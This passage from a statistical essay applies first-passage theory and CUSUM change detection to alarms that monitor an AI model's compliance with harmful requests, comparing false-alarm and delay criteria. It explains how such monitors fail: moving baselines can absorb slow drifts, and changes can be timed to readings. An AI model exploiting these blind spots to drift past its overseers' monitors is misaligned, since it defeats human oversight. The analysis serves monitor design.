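| 0 | 0 | infinite | 79 days | 25% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 300 days | 62 days | 16% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 60 days | 34 days | 1.2% | below one in a billion |

A drift of 0.01 lowers the mean waiting time from infinity to 300 days but shortens the median by only 17 days. The mean is a poor guide to what an operator would see, because half of the alarms ring within 62 days and a small minority take many years.

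The ratio also helps determine whether an operator could notice the drift before the alarm goes off. After $t$ days of perfect observation, an estimate of $\mu$ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt t$, so the error takes $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ days to shrink to the size of the drift. For a drift of 0.05, that is 100 days, longer than the mean wait of 60. For a drift of 0.01, it is 2,500 days, against a mean wait of 300. Whenever $a\mu/\sigma^2$ is below 1, the alarm goes off, on average, before an operator could tell clearly from the data that the metric was drifting.

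### Drift away from the threshold

A metric may also drift downwards, for example because each update makes a model slightly more cautious. The alarm can still ring if random movement carries the level up to 8% early on. Otherwise, the drift takes the level further and further below 8%.

To find the chance that the alarm ever rings, consider the quantity $\exp(2|\mu|X_t/\sigma^2)$. Huang's third identity implies that its mean stays at 1, its starting value, because the downward trend and the upward curve of the exponential cancel exactly. Until the alarm rings, the quantity stays between 0 and $\exp(2|\mu|a/\sigma^2)$, so optional stopping applies. In the end there are two possibilities. Either the level touches the threshold, where the quantity equals $\exp(2|\mu|a/\sigma^2)$, or it falls without limit and the quantity goes to zero. A mean of 1 therefore requires

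$$P(\text{the alarm ever rings}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2|\mu|a}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If we ignore the floor at zero, the chance is 30% with a downward drift of 0.05 points a day and 79% with a downward drift of 0.01.

Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review the use of first-passage times to model how long things such as illnesses, marriages and strikes last. In the strike model, the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. In medicine, they interpret the probability that the process never reaches the boundary as a "cure rate", because the patients whose process never reaches it are those the treatment has cured. Similarly, when a compliance rate really is falling, it is good if the alarm never sounds, so a short mean wait is the wrong goal for this alarm.

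When a metric drifts away from the threshold, the alarms that do ring are hard to distinguish from those on a metric drifting towards it. Changing $\mu$ from positive to negative multiplies the inverse Gaussian density by $\exp(-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2)$ but keeps its shape. So among metrics that drift down at 0.05 points a day, the alarms that ring have a mean wait of 60 days, the same as if the metrics drifted up at that rate. Only the number of silent alarms differs between the two cases. Mazzolo found that even a complete record, including silent alarms, may not identify the process. He constructed two other families of random processes, with drifts that vary with time and level, whose first-passage times have the same distribution as those of Brownian motion drifting away from the threshold.

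A second alarm at 2% helps here. At a downward drift of 0.05, Huang's formula for two boundaries gives a 77% chance that the lower alarm rings first, and the mean wait for either alarm is about 32 days.

### Exactly zero is a special case

Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero (2025), in *Three-level qualitative classification of financial risks under varying conditions*, classify companies by the first time their value falls to a default threshold. The risk is high if the mean time to default is finite, medium if default is certain but its mean time is infinite, and low if the company may never default. With constant drift and a fixed threshold, the risk is medium only when $\mu = 0$. They describe such borderline cases as the hardest to classify, because a small error in the estimated parameters changes the company's class.

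Over any period an operator could observe, however, the share of alarms that have rung changes smoothly as the drift passes through zero. In the running example, the share after one year is 66% at a drift of −0.01, 75% at zero and 84% at +0.01. The mean wait is infinite at −0.01 because some alarms never ring, infinite at zero even though all of them eventually ring, and 300 days at +0.01.

Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero also show that the mean wait can be finite even when the upward trend slows over time. If the average level rises as $\alpha\sqrt t$, the mean wait is finite when $\alpha$ is greater than $\sigma$ and infinite otherwise. The trend has to exceed the random spread, which grows as $\sigma\sqrt t$, and a constant drift always does so eventually.

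Engineers who model wear can assume that drift is not zero, because parts such as bearings and brake pads wear in one direction. *On competing risk and degradation processes* requires any useful model to have positive drift. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the compliance rate of an AI model must rise, so we cannot dismiss the argument for arbitrarily late alarms by assuming positive drift. Positive drift does weaken the argument, because the mean wait $a/\mu$ is then finite. But $a/\mu$ grows without bound as $\mu$ approaches zero, so no single limit covers all positive drifts.

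### When nobody knows the drift

Suppose an operator is sure that a metric drifts upwards but does not know how fast. Let $g(\mu)$ be the probability density of the possible drifts, each of which stays constant once nature has picked it. The mean wait is then the average of $a/\mu$:

$$E[T] = \int_0^\infty \frac{a}{\mu}\,g(\mu)\,d\mu.$$

If $g$ is at least some constant $c > 0$ for all drifts between 0 and a small value $\delta$, then

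$$E[T] \ge ac\int_0^\delta \frac{d\mu}{\mu} = \infty.$$

The mean wait is again infinite, even though every possible metric drifts towards the threshold and has a finite mean wait of its own. Suppose the drift is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1 points a day. The mean wait is infinite because very slow drifts have waits long enough to outweigh their rarity. Putting the average drift of 0.05 into $a/\mu$ would wrongly give 60 days.

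The average wait is infinite here too, but it diverges much more slowly than it does without drift. For large $t$, the chance that an alarm is still silent at time $t$ under an unknown drift is about $ca/2t$, so it falls as $1/t$ rather than $1/\sqrt t$. In the example, this chance is 4.8% after one year, 0.43% after ten and 0.04% after a hundred. If the operator counts each silent alarm's wait as the full length of the record, extending the record from one year to ten adds less than 40 days to the average, and so does extending it from ten years to a hundred. Without drift, each of these extensions more than tripled the average.

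Any minimum drift $\mu_{\min} > 0$ restores a finite mean, which can be at most $a/\mu_{\min}$. For drifts spread evenly between $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$, the mean is

$$E[T] = \frac{a\,\ln(\mu_{\max}/\mu_{\min})}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}.$$

With $\mu_{\max} = 0.1$, the mean wait is about 140 days if the minimum drift is 0.001 points a day and about 207 days if it is 0.0001. Each further division of the minimum by ten adds about 69 days. No realistic record is long enough to distinguish these minimums, since detecting a drift of 0.001 at a volatility of 0.5 would take (0.5/0.001)², or 250,000, days. The mean wait therefore depends on an assumption that the operator cannot check, but the median and the probability that the alarm has not sounded after a year hardly depend on it.

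The mean wait is finite whenever the average of $1/\mu$ is finite. A positive minimum drift guarantees this, but it is also enough for the density of $\mu$ to fall to zero in proportion to $\mu$ as the drift approaches zero. If the density rises linearly from zero at $\mu = 0$ to its peak at 0.1, the mean wait is 60 days.

Common statistical practice does not meet this condition. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) assumes a normal distribution for the unknown rate of wear, as most of the literature does. A normal distribution has positive density at zero and at negative drifts, where the alarm may never ring. If the drift has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than 1% of metrics drift downwards. Only about one alarm in 1,200 never rings, but this is enough to make the mean waiting time infinite.

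Variation between metrics also produces more early alarms. Fedotov, Fears and Han (2026), in *The impact of population heterogeneity on the redundancy principle*, compared identical random walkers with a population whose jump rates and directional biases varied around the same averages. For a target 50 steps away, the most likely arrival time was about 208 time units for the identical walkers and about 18 for the mixed population, because some of the mixed walkers had a strong bias towards the target. Others had a bias away from it and might never arrive, so the mean was infinite. In the mixed population, a walker that has already moved towards the target is more likely to continue, because its past movement is evidence of its bias. An operator can likewise treat a rise in a compliance rate as evidence of upward drift, though volatility limits the strength of that evidence.

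### A trend and a step

Everything so far assumes that the level moves gradually. An update can instead change a model's behaviour overnight, and the wait then depends on the size of the step differently than it does on the rate of a trend.

If an update lifts compliance from 5% to 10%, above the 8% threshold, the alarm goes off at the next check unless the level has fallen by 2 points by then. With daily checks, the wait is therefore at most a day, regardless of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A smaller step, such as from 5% to 7%, leaves the level 1 point below the threshold instead of 3, so the earlier formulas apply with $a = 1$. At a drift of 0.05, the mean wait falls from 60 days to 20. With no drift, the median falls from 79 days to about 9, and the chance that the alarm has not gone off after a year falls from 25% to 8%, but the mean is still infinite.

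The smaller step is most troublesome when the level is otherwise constant, as in Xie's simplest model. The level then stays at 7% and never reaches the 8% threshold, so only sampling error could set off a fixed-threshold alarm. This is one reason to use alarms that add up small deviations. A slow trend may start with a much smaller change than 2 points, but it always reaches the threshold eventually.

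Fitting a trend to a sudden jump gives false predictions. If the level was 5% forty days ago and is 7% today, a straight line through the two points rises 0.05 points a day and reaches 8% in another 20 days. But if a single update caused the whole rise, there is no reason to expect further movement. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026), which models the gradual wear of machines, acknowledges this limit and recommends a piecewise model for abrupt transitions, with the switch time estimated from the data.

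Repeated steps in one direction add up to a drift. If a provider updates a model every 90 days and each update adds half a point, the level reaches 8% at the sixth update, after 540 days. Dividing the distance of 3 points by the average rate of 0.5/90 points a day gives the same figure. But the chance of an alarm is zero between updates, so an operator would do better to test the model right after each update than to spread the same number of tests evenly over the year.

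## What counts as a delay and what counts as a false alarm

The argument for arbitrarily late alarms does not specify when the delay begins. Let $\nu$ be the day on which the model's behaviour changes. If the alarm rings on day $T \geq \nu$, the delay is $T-\nu$. If it rings earlier, it is a false alarm. If behaviour never changes, $\nu$ is infinite and every alarm is false. Unless $\nu$ is specified, the infinite mean of $T$ could describe either a bad alarm or one that almost never rings falsely.

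### Two meanings of the infinite mean

Suppose first that the model's true rate of compliance with harmful requests stays at 5%, but a provider keeps updating the judge model, and each update randomly makes the judge slightly stricter or more lenient. The measured rate therefore wanders without drift. Sampling error alone would not cause this, because it is independent in each test and does not accumulate. Any alarm at 8% is false, and the operator should want the wait for one to be as long as possible.

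If the judge is stable and the model's level wanders, reaching 8% is a real event, and a continuous alarm reports it at once. The operator may still regret the time the level spent between 5% and 8% beforehand. We can find the distribution of that time by cutting every stretch below 5% out of the path and joining the rest. The resulting path bounces off 5% and behaves exactly like the distance of a driftless path from its start. That distance first reaches 3 points when the two-sided alarm at 2% and 8% goes off. So the time above 5% before the one-sided alarm has the same distribution as the wait for the two-sided alarm, with a mean of only 36 days.

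The rest of the infinite mean is time during which the model complied with fewer harmful requests than at release. The excess harm on the days above 5% also has a finite mean, $a^3/3\sigma^2$, which is equivalent to one extra percentage point of compliance for 36 days. If the model receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, it complies on average with about 3,600 more of them on those days than it would have at a constant 5%.

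One definition makes the expected delay infinite. If the level was constant and then began to wander, an operator could count the start of the wandering as the behaviour change. The delay is then a full first-passage time, including any years the level spends below 5%. But an operator who cares about instability itself should use the two-sided alarm.

### The criteria of Shiryaev, Lorden and Pollak

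Statisticians have standard ways of weighing delay against false alarms, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey. Write $E_\nu$ for a mean when the change comes on day $\nu$, and $E_\infty$ for a mean when it never comes. The usual limit on false alarms is the *average run length* constraint,

$$E_\infty[T] \ge \gamma,$$

where the operator chooses $\gamma$, say 1,000 days, and then looks for the alarm with the shortest delay among those that comply. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, note that if the operator restarts the alarm after every ring, $E_\infty[T]$ is also the average gap between false alarms.

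The delay depends on when the change comes, and no alarm that meets the constraint has the shortest delay for every date, as Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, point out. So there has to be some rule for combining the dates. Albert Shiryaev treated $\nu$ as random, with probability $\pi_n$ of falling on day $n$, and minimised the average delay under a limit on the probability of a false alarm:

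$$\text{minimise } \sum_n \pi_n E_n[(T-n)^+] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(T<\nu)\le\alpha.$$

Here $(T-n)^+$ is the delay if the alarm comes after the change, and zero otherwise. Gary Lorden assumed no probabilities for $\nu$. He took the worst date and, for that date, the worst history of readings before it:

$$\sup_{n}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_n[(T-n)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}].$$

("Ess sup" means the largest value over all histories, ignoring a set of probability zero.) Moshe Pollak also took the worst date, but averaged over the histories in which no alarm had rung yet:

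$$\sup_{n}\ E_n[T-n \mid T\ge n].$$

Lorden and Pollak both minimised their delays under the average run length constraint.

The three criteria can give very different delays for the same alarm. Suppose the level wanders without drift from the start, which the operator accepts as normal, and on day $\nu$ it acquires an upward drift of 0.05 points a day. If the level is then $x$ points above its start, the mean delay of the 8% alarm is $(3-x)/0.05$ days. By Lorden's criterion the delay is infinite, because the level may have fallen arbitrarily far before the change. (A floor at zero would cap it at 160 days.) Pollak's criterion uses the average distance to the threshold among paths that have not yet set off the alarm. Since the average over all paths stays at 5%, this distance is $a/P(T>\nu)$. The mean delay is then about 243 days if the change comes after one year and about 760 if it comes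 after ten. It is finite for every change date but grows without limit as the date gets later, so the worst case is again infinite.

Shiryaev's average delay is 60 days. An alarm that rings before the change counts as zero delay, so the average for any given change date is $P(T>\nu)$ times Pollak's delay, and the probability cancels to leave $a/\mu$. The alarm does poorly on the other half of Shiryaev's criterion, the probability of a false alarm. If the date of the change is exponentially distributed with a mean of one year, 64% of alarms ring before the change.

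*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) attributes such differences to assumptions about how the change comes about, and it allows the change time to depend on the observed history. Lorden's criterion would suit a developer who loosens a model's refusals because recent compliance readings were low, since the change then comes just when the level is far from the threshold. Pollak's is the fairer measure if the timing is unrelated to the readings.

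### An infinite run length with early alarms

In the wandering judge example, the model does not change, so every alarm is false. Half of all such alarms ring within $2.2(a/\sigma)^2$ days, which is 79 days here. The fixed threshold still looks superb by the standard measures. Its $E_\infty[T]$ is infinite, so it satisfies the average run length constraint for any $\gamma$, and if the model's level did begin to drift upwards by 0.05 points a day on the first day, the mean delay would be 60 days.

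Restarting the alarm does not make the mean a useful measure of false alarms. Suppose that after each false alarm the operator moves the threshold to 3 points above the current reading. The false-alarm rate, defined as $1/E_\infty[T]$, is zero, yet the operator gets about 2.1 false alarms on average in the first year and 7.5 in the first ten years. The number of false alarms grows only as $\sqrt t$, so the rate does tend to zero, but far too slowly to matter during the life of a model.

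For many other alarms the mean is informative, because the time to a false alarm is nearly exponential and so its mean determines the whole distribution. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives this as the reason average run length can be a complete measure of false alarms. In *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), on monitoring patients after a heart attack, an average run length of 180 measurements corresponds to a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, and an average of about 1,203 corresponds to a 5% chance. The threshold on the wandering judge has an infinite average run length but a 44% chance of a false alarm within 60 days.

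Alarm times under the fixed threshold don't follow the exponential pattern because the chance of an alarm changes over time. If no alarm has sounded yet, the chance of one in the next 30 days is 27% at the start, 31% after a week and only 4% after a year.

This failure can also occur without Brownian motion. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) constructs an alarm that chooses at random among several branches. When there is no change, it usually takes a branch that rings after two readings on average, but one rare branch waits long enough to raise the overall mean to any required $\gamma$. After a change, its expected delay is at most two readings, whatever the history. The alarm therefore satisfies both the run length constraint and Lorden's criterion, even though it nearly always rings almost immediately.

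An upper limit on the mean wait limits how often alarms come very late. If the mean is at most 60 days, no more than a tenth of waits can exceed 600 days, because those waits alone would otherwise bring the mean above 60. The run length constraint is instead a lower limit on a mean, which implies only that some waits are long.

### A probability and a date

What an operator can use instead is a statement about a quantile:

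$$P_\infty(T\le N)\le\alpha.$$

The false-alarm criterion requires that, if nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm within $N$ days is at most $\alpha$. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019) show in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* that this criterion also guarantees an average run length of at least $N(1-\alpha)$. Users of industrial control charts seem to have long wanted such a criterion. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) quotes Emmanuel Yashchin's 1985 remark that a user typically feels uneasy about specifying an average and would rather have a 99% chance of no false alarm during, for example, a shift.

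For the wandering judge, the criterion requires a distance of

$$a \ge \sigma\sqrt N\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2).$$

The threshold must be 18.7 points above the start, near 24%, to keep the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 5%. With a threshold of 8%, the chance of a false alarm in that year is 75%. The average run length is infinite for both thresholds, so it cannot be used to compare them.

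A limit on false alarms in the first $N$ days does not guarantee the same limit in later periods, as the rise from 27% to 31% after a week illustrates. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$ in every window of $m$ readings, given no alarm before the window starts. They prove that this condition implies an average run length of at least $1+m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, but that no run length constraint implies the condition. With a 5% limit for every window of 30 daily readings, the average run length is at least 571 days.

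A stricter criterion limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, observe that keeping this chance below one makes the average run length infinite, because the alarm then has some chance of never ringing. The converse fails for the wandering judge, whose alarm has an infinite average run length but is certain to ring falsely. Tartakovsky, in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, notes that so strict a limit also makes the worst-case delay infinite. An operator who will retire the model in two years has little reason to accept longer delays in exchange for protection beyond that date.

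Delay should also be specified by a quantile. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) uses the *latency*, which is the shortest time that the delay has at most a chosen small probability of exceeding. If wandering itself is the behaviour change, the fixed threshold has an infinite mean delay but a 10% latency of 6.2 years. This latency is still poor, but an operator can compare it with those of other alarms. A complete specification would give $N$ and $\alpha$ for an unchanged model, and a latency for each behaviour change that the operator wants to catch.

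### A near miss and a lucky alarm

Suppose a series of updates raises the level steadily from 5% to 7.9% over 30 days, and the provider reverses them over the next 30, returning the level to 5%. The 8% alarm does not go off during these 60 days. That is correct if 8% is the point at which compliance becomes unacceptable. If the climb was itself the behaviour change, the alarm missed it, and $T-\nu$ is a poor measure of the miss. If the alarm goes off two years later for some other reason, $T-\nu$ gives a delay of two years, although there was nothing left to detect after the first 60 days.

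The criteria of Shiryaev, Lorden and Pollak, in their standard form, assume a change that persists. For temporary changes, Sokolov and colleagues distinguish cases where a late alarm is still useful, such as water contamination, from cases where it is worthless, such as an attack that has already succeeded. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, count an alarm as a success only if $\nu\le T<\nu+\xi$, where $\xi$ is a window the operator chooses. The climb to 7.9% is a miss under that rule. It also did more harm than a single day at 8%, which would set off the alarm. Its excess over 5% totals 87 percentage-point-days, compared with 3 for the single day.

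The opposite error is to credit an alarm with detecting a change that did not cause it. Suppose an update on day 7 affects only how the model writes code, and the compliance alarm rings on day 20 because the judge's scoring has wandered. The standard theory counts this as a true detection with a delay of 13 days, because Tartakovsky's definition, like the others, requires only that the alarm not precede the change. A time limit does not remove the problem. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) counts any alarm within a set window around the change as correct, and if the window covers the 30 days after the update, there is a 31% chance that the judge's wandering triggers an alarm that counts as correct.

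An alarm that ignores all readings and rings at random with probability 1% each day has an average run length of 100 days. Its mean delay after a change is 99 days, and it rings within 30 days of 26% of changes. To show that a real alarm responds to updates, an operator therefore has to find that it rings within 30 days of an update more often than within 30 days of comparable dates without one.

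## Alarms that accumulate evidence

A fixed-threshold alarm uses one reading at a time. Suppose an update raises a model's compliance rate from 5% to 6% and the rate then stays there, as in the simplest statistical model that Xie describes. The rate never reaches the 8% threshold, and if each daily reading has a standard error of 2 points, a single reading is weak evidence of the rise. The average of thirty readings is much stronger evidence, because its standard error is only 0.37 points. An alarm can use this evidence by keeping a running sum.

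### A running sum is close to Brownian motion

Let $x_n$ be the reading on day $n$, and suppose the level stays at exactly 5%. The operator adds up the deviations from 5%:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - 5).$$

The level stays constant, but the sum wanders because each day adds a new independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the sum is exactly a Brownian motion observed once a day. Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007) describe Brownian motion as the continuous-time equivalent of normal readings in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*.

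For other errors, the justification is a theorem that Monroe Donsker proved in 1951. If the errors are independent and share one distribution with mean zero and finite standard deviation $s$, then as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{S_{\lfloor nt\rfloor}}{s\sqrt n} \to B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion with a volatility of 1. The central limit theorem makes this claim about the end point of the sum. Donsker's theorem extends it to the whole path, so the chance that the sum has touched a given limit also approaches the Brownian value.

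First-passage theory therefore applies to such an alarm by construction, so premise 1 of the argument for late alarms, that the level itself moves like Brownian motion, is no longer needed. The volatility is now the error of a reading, 2 points per square root of a day. These errors must be independent, but in real readings they may not be.

Summing also makes the exact shape of the error distribution less important. An operator who asks 119 harmful questions once each, at a true rate of 5%, gets an error of 2 points. A normal distribution with that error gives a 0.1% chance of a reading above 11.2%, but the exact binomial chance is 0.26%. An alarm on single readings depends entirely on that tail, whereas a sum over many days is much closer to normal.

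### Resetting the sum at zero

An alarm that rings when $S_n$ reaches a limit $h$ has a form of the problem described in the earlier sections. While the level stays at 5%, the sum has no drift, so the mean wait for a false alarm is infinite. But after a year the sum has a standard deviation of 38 points and may well be 40 points below zero. If the level then rises to 6%, the sum gains about 1 point a day, so it takes about 40 days just to return to zero.

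The remedy is to reset the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. A driftless sum with this floor takes as long to reach $h$, on average, as an ordinary driftless path takes to set off a two-sided alarm at $h$ and $-h$:

$$E[T] = \frac{h^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With a limit of 19.5 points and a volatility of 2, the mean time to alarm is 95 days. Without the floor, the mean was infinite because paths could fall far below the start.

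A false alarm every 95 days is too frequent for most operators, and a higher limit would delay true alarms. The sum needs to drift slightly downward while nothing has changed and upward after a change.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", achieves this by subtracting a larger reference value from each reading. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a paper on Gary Lorden's work, traces the ideas behind such alarms to Walter Shewhart's control charts and Wald's sequential tests. The operator first chooses the shift $\delta$ that the alarm should catch, here 1 point. The reference value lies halfway between the old and the new level, at 5.5%. Every day the operator then does the following:

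1. Subtract 5.5 from the reading.
2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
4. If the total has reached the limit, ring the alarm.

The total is $C_n = \max(0,\ C_{n-1} + x_n - 5.5)$. Readings of 4.3%, 7.5%, 6.1% and 2.4% give totals of 0, 2.0, 2.6 and 0. At a level of 5%, the total loses half a point a day on average and the resets keep it near zero, while at 6% it gains half a point a day on average.

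The total also helps with diagnosis, because the last time it stood at zero is an estimate of when the change happened (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series*). An operator can compare that date with the dates of updates.

The halfway point comes from likelihoods. For normal readings, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is at 6% than at 5% is

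$$\ell(x_n) = \frac{\delta}{s^2}\left(x_n - 5 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) = \frac{x_n - 5.5}{4}.$$

A reading of 7.5% has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as probable at the higher level as at the lower one. CUSUM adds up these log-likelihood ratios. A limit of 19.5 points equals 4.87 in log-likelihood units.

### The mean waits

Let $f(y)$ be the mean remaining wait when the total is at $y$, and suppose the total has drift $m$ and volatility $\sigma$. Then

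$$m f'(y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f''(y) = -1, \qquad f'(0) = 0, \qquad f(h) = 0.$$

The equation expresses that the remaining wait shrinks by one day per day on average. The condition at 0 comes from the reset, and the condition at $h$ from the alarm. Solving for a start at zero gives

$$E[T] = \frac1m\left[h - \frac{\sigma^2}{2m}\left(1 - e^{-2mh/\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

which tends to $h^2/\sigma^2$ as $m$ goes to zero. *Sequential change detection revisited* derives a more general version, in which resets happen only at random moments, and credits the ordinary CUSUM formula to a 1975 paper by Taylor.

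Now let $\theta = \delta/s$ be the shift in noise standard deviations, here 0.5. In log-likelihood units the total has volatility $\theta$, and its drift is $-\theta^2/2$ before the shift and $+\theta^2/2$ after it. The formula becomes

$$\text{average run length} = \frac{2}{\theta^2}\left(e^h - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\theta^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give both formulas and explain why the delay is a worst case. The total cannot be below zero when the change occurs, so the expected delay is longest if the total is zero then, and shorter if random errors have already raised it. The reset rules out the very low starting points that made the fixed threshold's delay infinite under Lorden's criterion.

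The delay on a single path can be far from the mean, as in an example from the survey by Xie and colleagues. The readings have a noise of 1, their mean rises by 0.1 at reading 500, and a CUSUM alarm with a limit of 2 goes off 60 readings later. This is unusually quick, since the formula gives a mean delay of 227 readings when the total starts at zero. With a limit of 1, the same readings set off a false alarm at reading 112, close to the mean of 144 readings.

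### CUSUM against a threshold on single readings

Suppose the operator accepts an average run length of 1,000 days. For CUSUM, this requires $8(e^h - h - 1) = 1{,}000$, so $h = 4.87$. The mean delay after a 1-point shift is then $8(e^{-4.87} + 3.87)$, or about 31 days.

A threshold on single readings must have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, which puts it at 11.2%, or 3.09 standard deviations above 5%. At 8%, it would give a false alarm about every 15 days. After the shift, the 11.2% threshold is 2.59 standard deviations above the new level, so each day's reading has a 0.48% chance of exceeding it, and the mean delay is about 208 days.

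The gap widens if the operator wants fewer false alarms. For an average run length of 10,000 days, the detection delay is about 49 days with CUSUM and about 1,550 with the single-reading threshold. In CUSUM, the run length grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

Simply pooling readings gives most of the advantage. An operator could average the readings over 30-day blocks and set a threshold of 5.7% on the average. That alarm also has an average run length of 1,000 days, and it detects the shift in about 37 days if the shift comes at the start of a block.

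The Brownian formulas leave out overshoot, but real totals jump past the limit and also jump below zero before a reset. Siegmund's correction adds 0.583 noise standard deviations to the limit in the formulas for each kind of jump, or 2.3 points in total. With daily readings, a limit of 19.5 points therefore gives an average run length of about 1,820 days instead of 1,000, and lowering the limit to 17.2 brings it back to 1,000. The delay at the lower limit is still about 31 days, because the same correction applies to the formulas for run length and delay.

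### When CUSUM is the best possible alarm

Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM asymptotically minimises his measure of worst-case delay as the required average run length grows. George Moustakides in 1986 and Ya'acov Ritov in 1990 proved that it is exactly optimal by that measure for every required run length. *Sequential change detection revisited* credits Shiryaev and Beibel with the corresponding result for Brownian motion in 1996. Under Pollak's criterion, CUSUM is only asymptotically optimal.

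These proofs assume that the readings are independent, that the operator knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change is permanent. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) adds that the optimality depends on the harm growing linearly with the delay. If the harm grows fast enough, for example because users share a successful way of misusing the model, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best alarm. A modified CUSUM is optimal when the harm grows exponentially.

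Xie and colleagues report in their survey that the threshold on single readings is optimal in a different sense, because it maximises the chance of catching a change on the day it occurs. That aim is sensible if a single day of bad behaviour does most of the damage, but in the example the chance is only 0.48%.

Operators usually follow several metrics. Zhang and colleagues studied an alarm that runs one CUSUM per metric and goes off when any CUSUM reaches its limit. This alarm is asymptotically optimal for detecting the first change, even if the metrics' errors are correlated.

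An operator can run two CUSUMs on the same metric, one to catch rises and the other to catch falls. Hadjiliadis and Poor show that the best pair has equal limits if the two shifts are the same size. With equal limits, the pair gives false alarms twice as often as either CUSUM alone, so each needs an average run length of 2,000 days to keep the pair's at 1,000. This increases the delay in detecting a 1-point rise from 31 days to about 36.

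### Shifts of unknown size

An operator rarely knows how large the next shift will be. The following delays are for a CUSUM tuned to 1 point and a threshold on single readings, both with an average run length of 1,000 days:

| Actual shift | CUSUM tuned to 1 point | Threshold on single readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 95 days | 444 days |
| 1 point | 31 days | 208 days |
| 2 points | 12 days | 55 days |
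| 4 points | 5 days | 7 days |

Tuning CUSUM to the wrong size of shift adds little delay. A shift of 0.5 points takes 95 days to detect, compared with 83 for the best CUSUM for that size, and a shift of 2 points takes 12 days, compared with about 10. The single-reading threshold is faster for very large shifts. It detects a jump of 6 points in about 2 days, compared with about 4 for CUSUM. Running both is a common compromise in quality control.

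Another approach estimates the shift from the readings. For every possible start date $k$, the *generalised likelihood ratio* takes the shift that fits the later readings best. For normal readings this gives

$$G_n = \max_{k<n}\ \frac{\left(\sum_{i=k+1}^n (x_i-5)\right)^2}{2s^2(n-k)},$$

where a one-sided alarm counts only positive sums. The operator can no longer update a single total, because the best start date may change with each reading. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, note that the work per reading grows without limit unless the operator considers only recent start dates. They propose estimating the shift from a short window of past readings and putting the estimate into the ordinary CUSUM update. This is also asymptotically optimal, if the window grows more slowly than the logarithm of the required run length. For an operator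 with one reading a day, computing time hardly matters and the full search is affordable.

### Gradual trends

If the level rises gradually, a CUSUM tuned to a step accumulates evidence slowly at first. Suppose the level climbs from 5% by 0.05 points a day. The total tends to fall for the first ten days, while the level is below the reference value of 5.5%, and then grows faster every day. Without noise, it would reach 19.5 points on about day 38, when the level is 6.9%. If the level rose by 0.01 points a day, this would take about 112 days. Noise makes both alarms go off earlier, because resets can only raise the total. The level itself would take 60 days to reach 8% at the faster rate and 300 days at the slower one.

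An alarm designed for the trend has to keep track of when the trend began, since the expected reading depends on how long it has lasted. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) treats changes that keep evolving. Its statistic is

$$W_n = \max_{k\le n} \sum_{i=k}^n Z_{i,k},$$

where $Z_{i,k}$ is the log-likelihood ratio of reading $i$ if the change began on day $k$. As with the generalised likelihood ratio, no simple update exists, and the paper limits the search to a window of recent start dates. In one of its examples the most likely start date moves backwards as readings arrive, which cannot happen with an ordinary CUSUM.

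For a trend of $\beta$ points a day, the expected log-likelihood ratio after $n$ days is about $\beta^2n^3/6s^2$. At 0.05 points a day, this passes 4.87 on day 36, compared with day 38 for the simple CUSUM. So the specialised alarm gains little here, even when the operator knows the slope.

A moving baseline does far more harm than a badly tuned step. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) warns that methods which keep re-estimating normal behaviour can treat the start of a slow transition as normal, which delays the alarm or makes it miss the change altogether. If the operator compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days, that average is about 15 days out of date, so a trend of 0.01 points a day always looks like a shift of about 0.15 points. Because this is less than the half point that CUSUM subtracts, the total keeps falling back to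 zero, and the level could climb to 20% with only chance setting off the alarm. The paper's own method models the transition explicitly and tracks its probability with a particle filter, a simulation that keeps many candidate histories and reweights them after each reading. The simplest protection is a baseline that stays fixed from release.

### Checking every day without using up the guarantee

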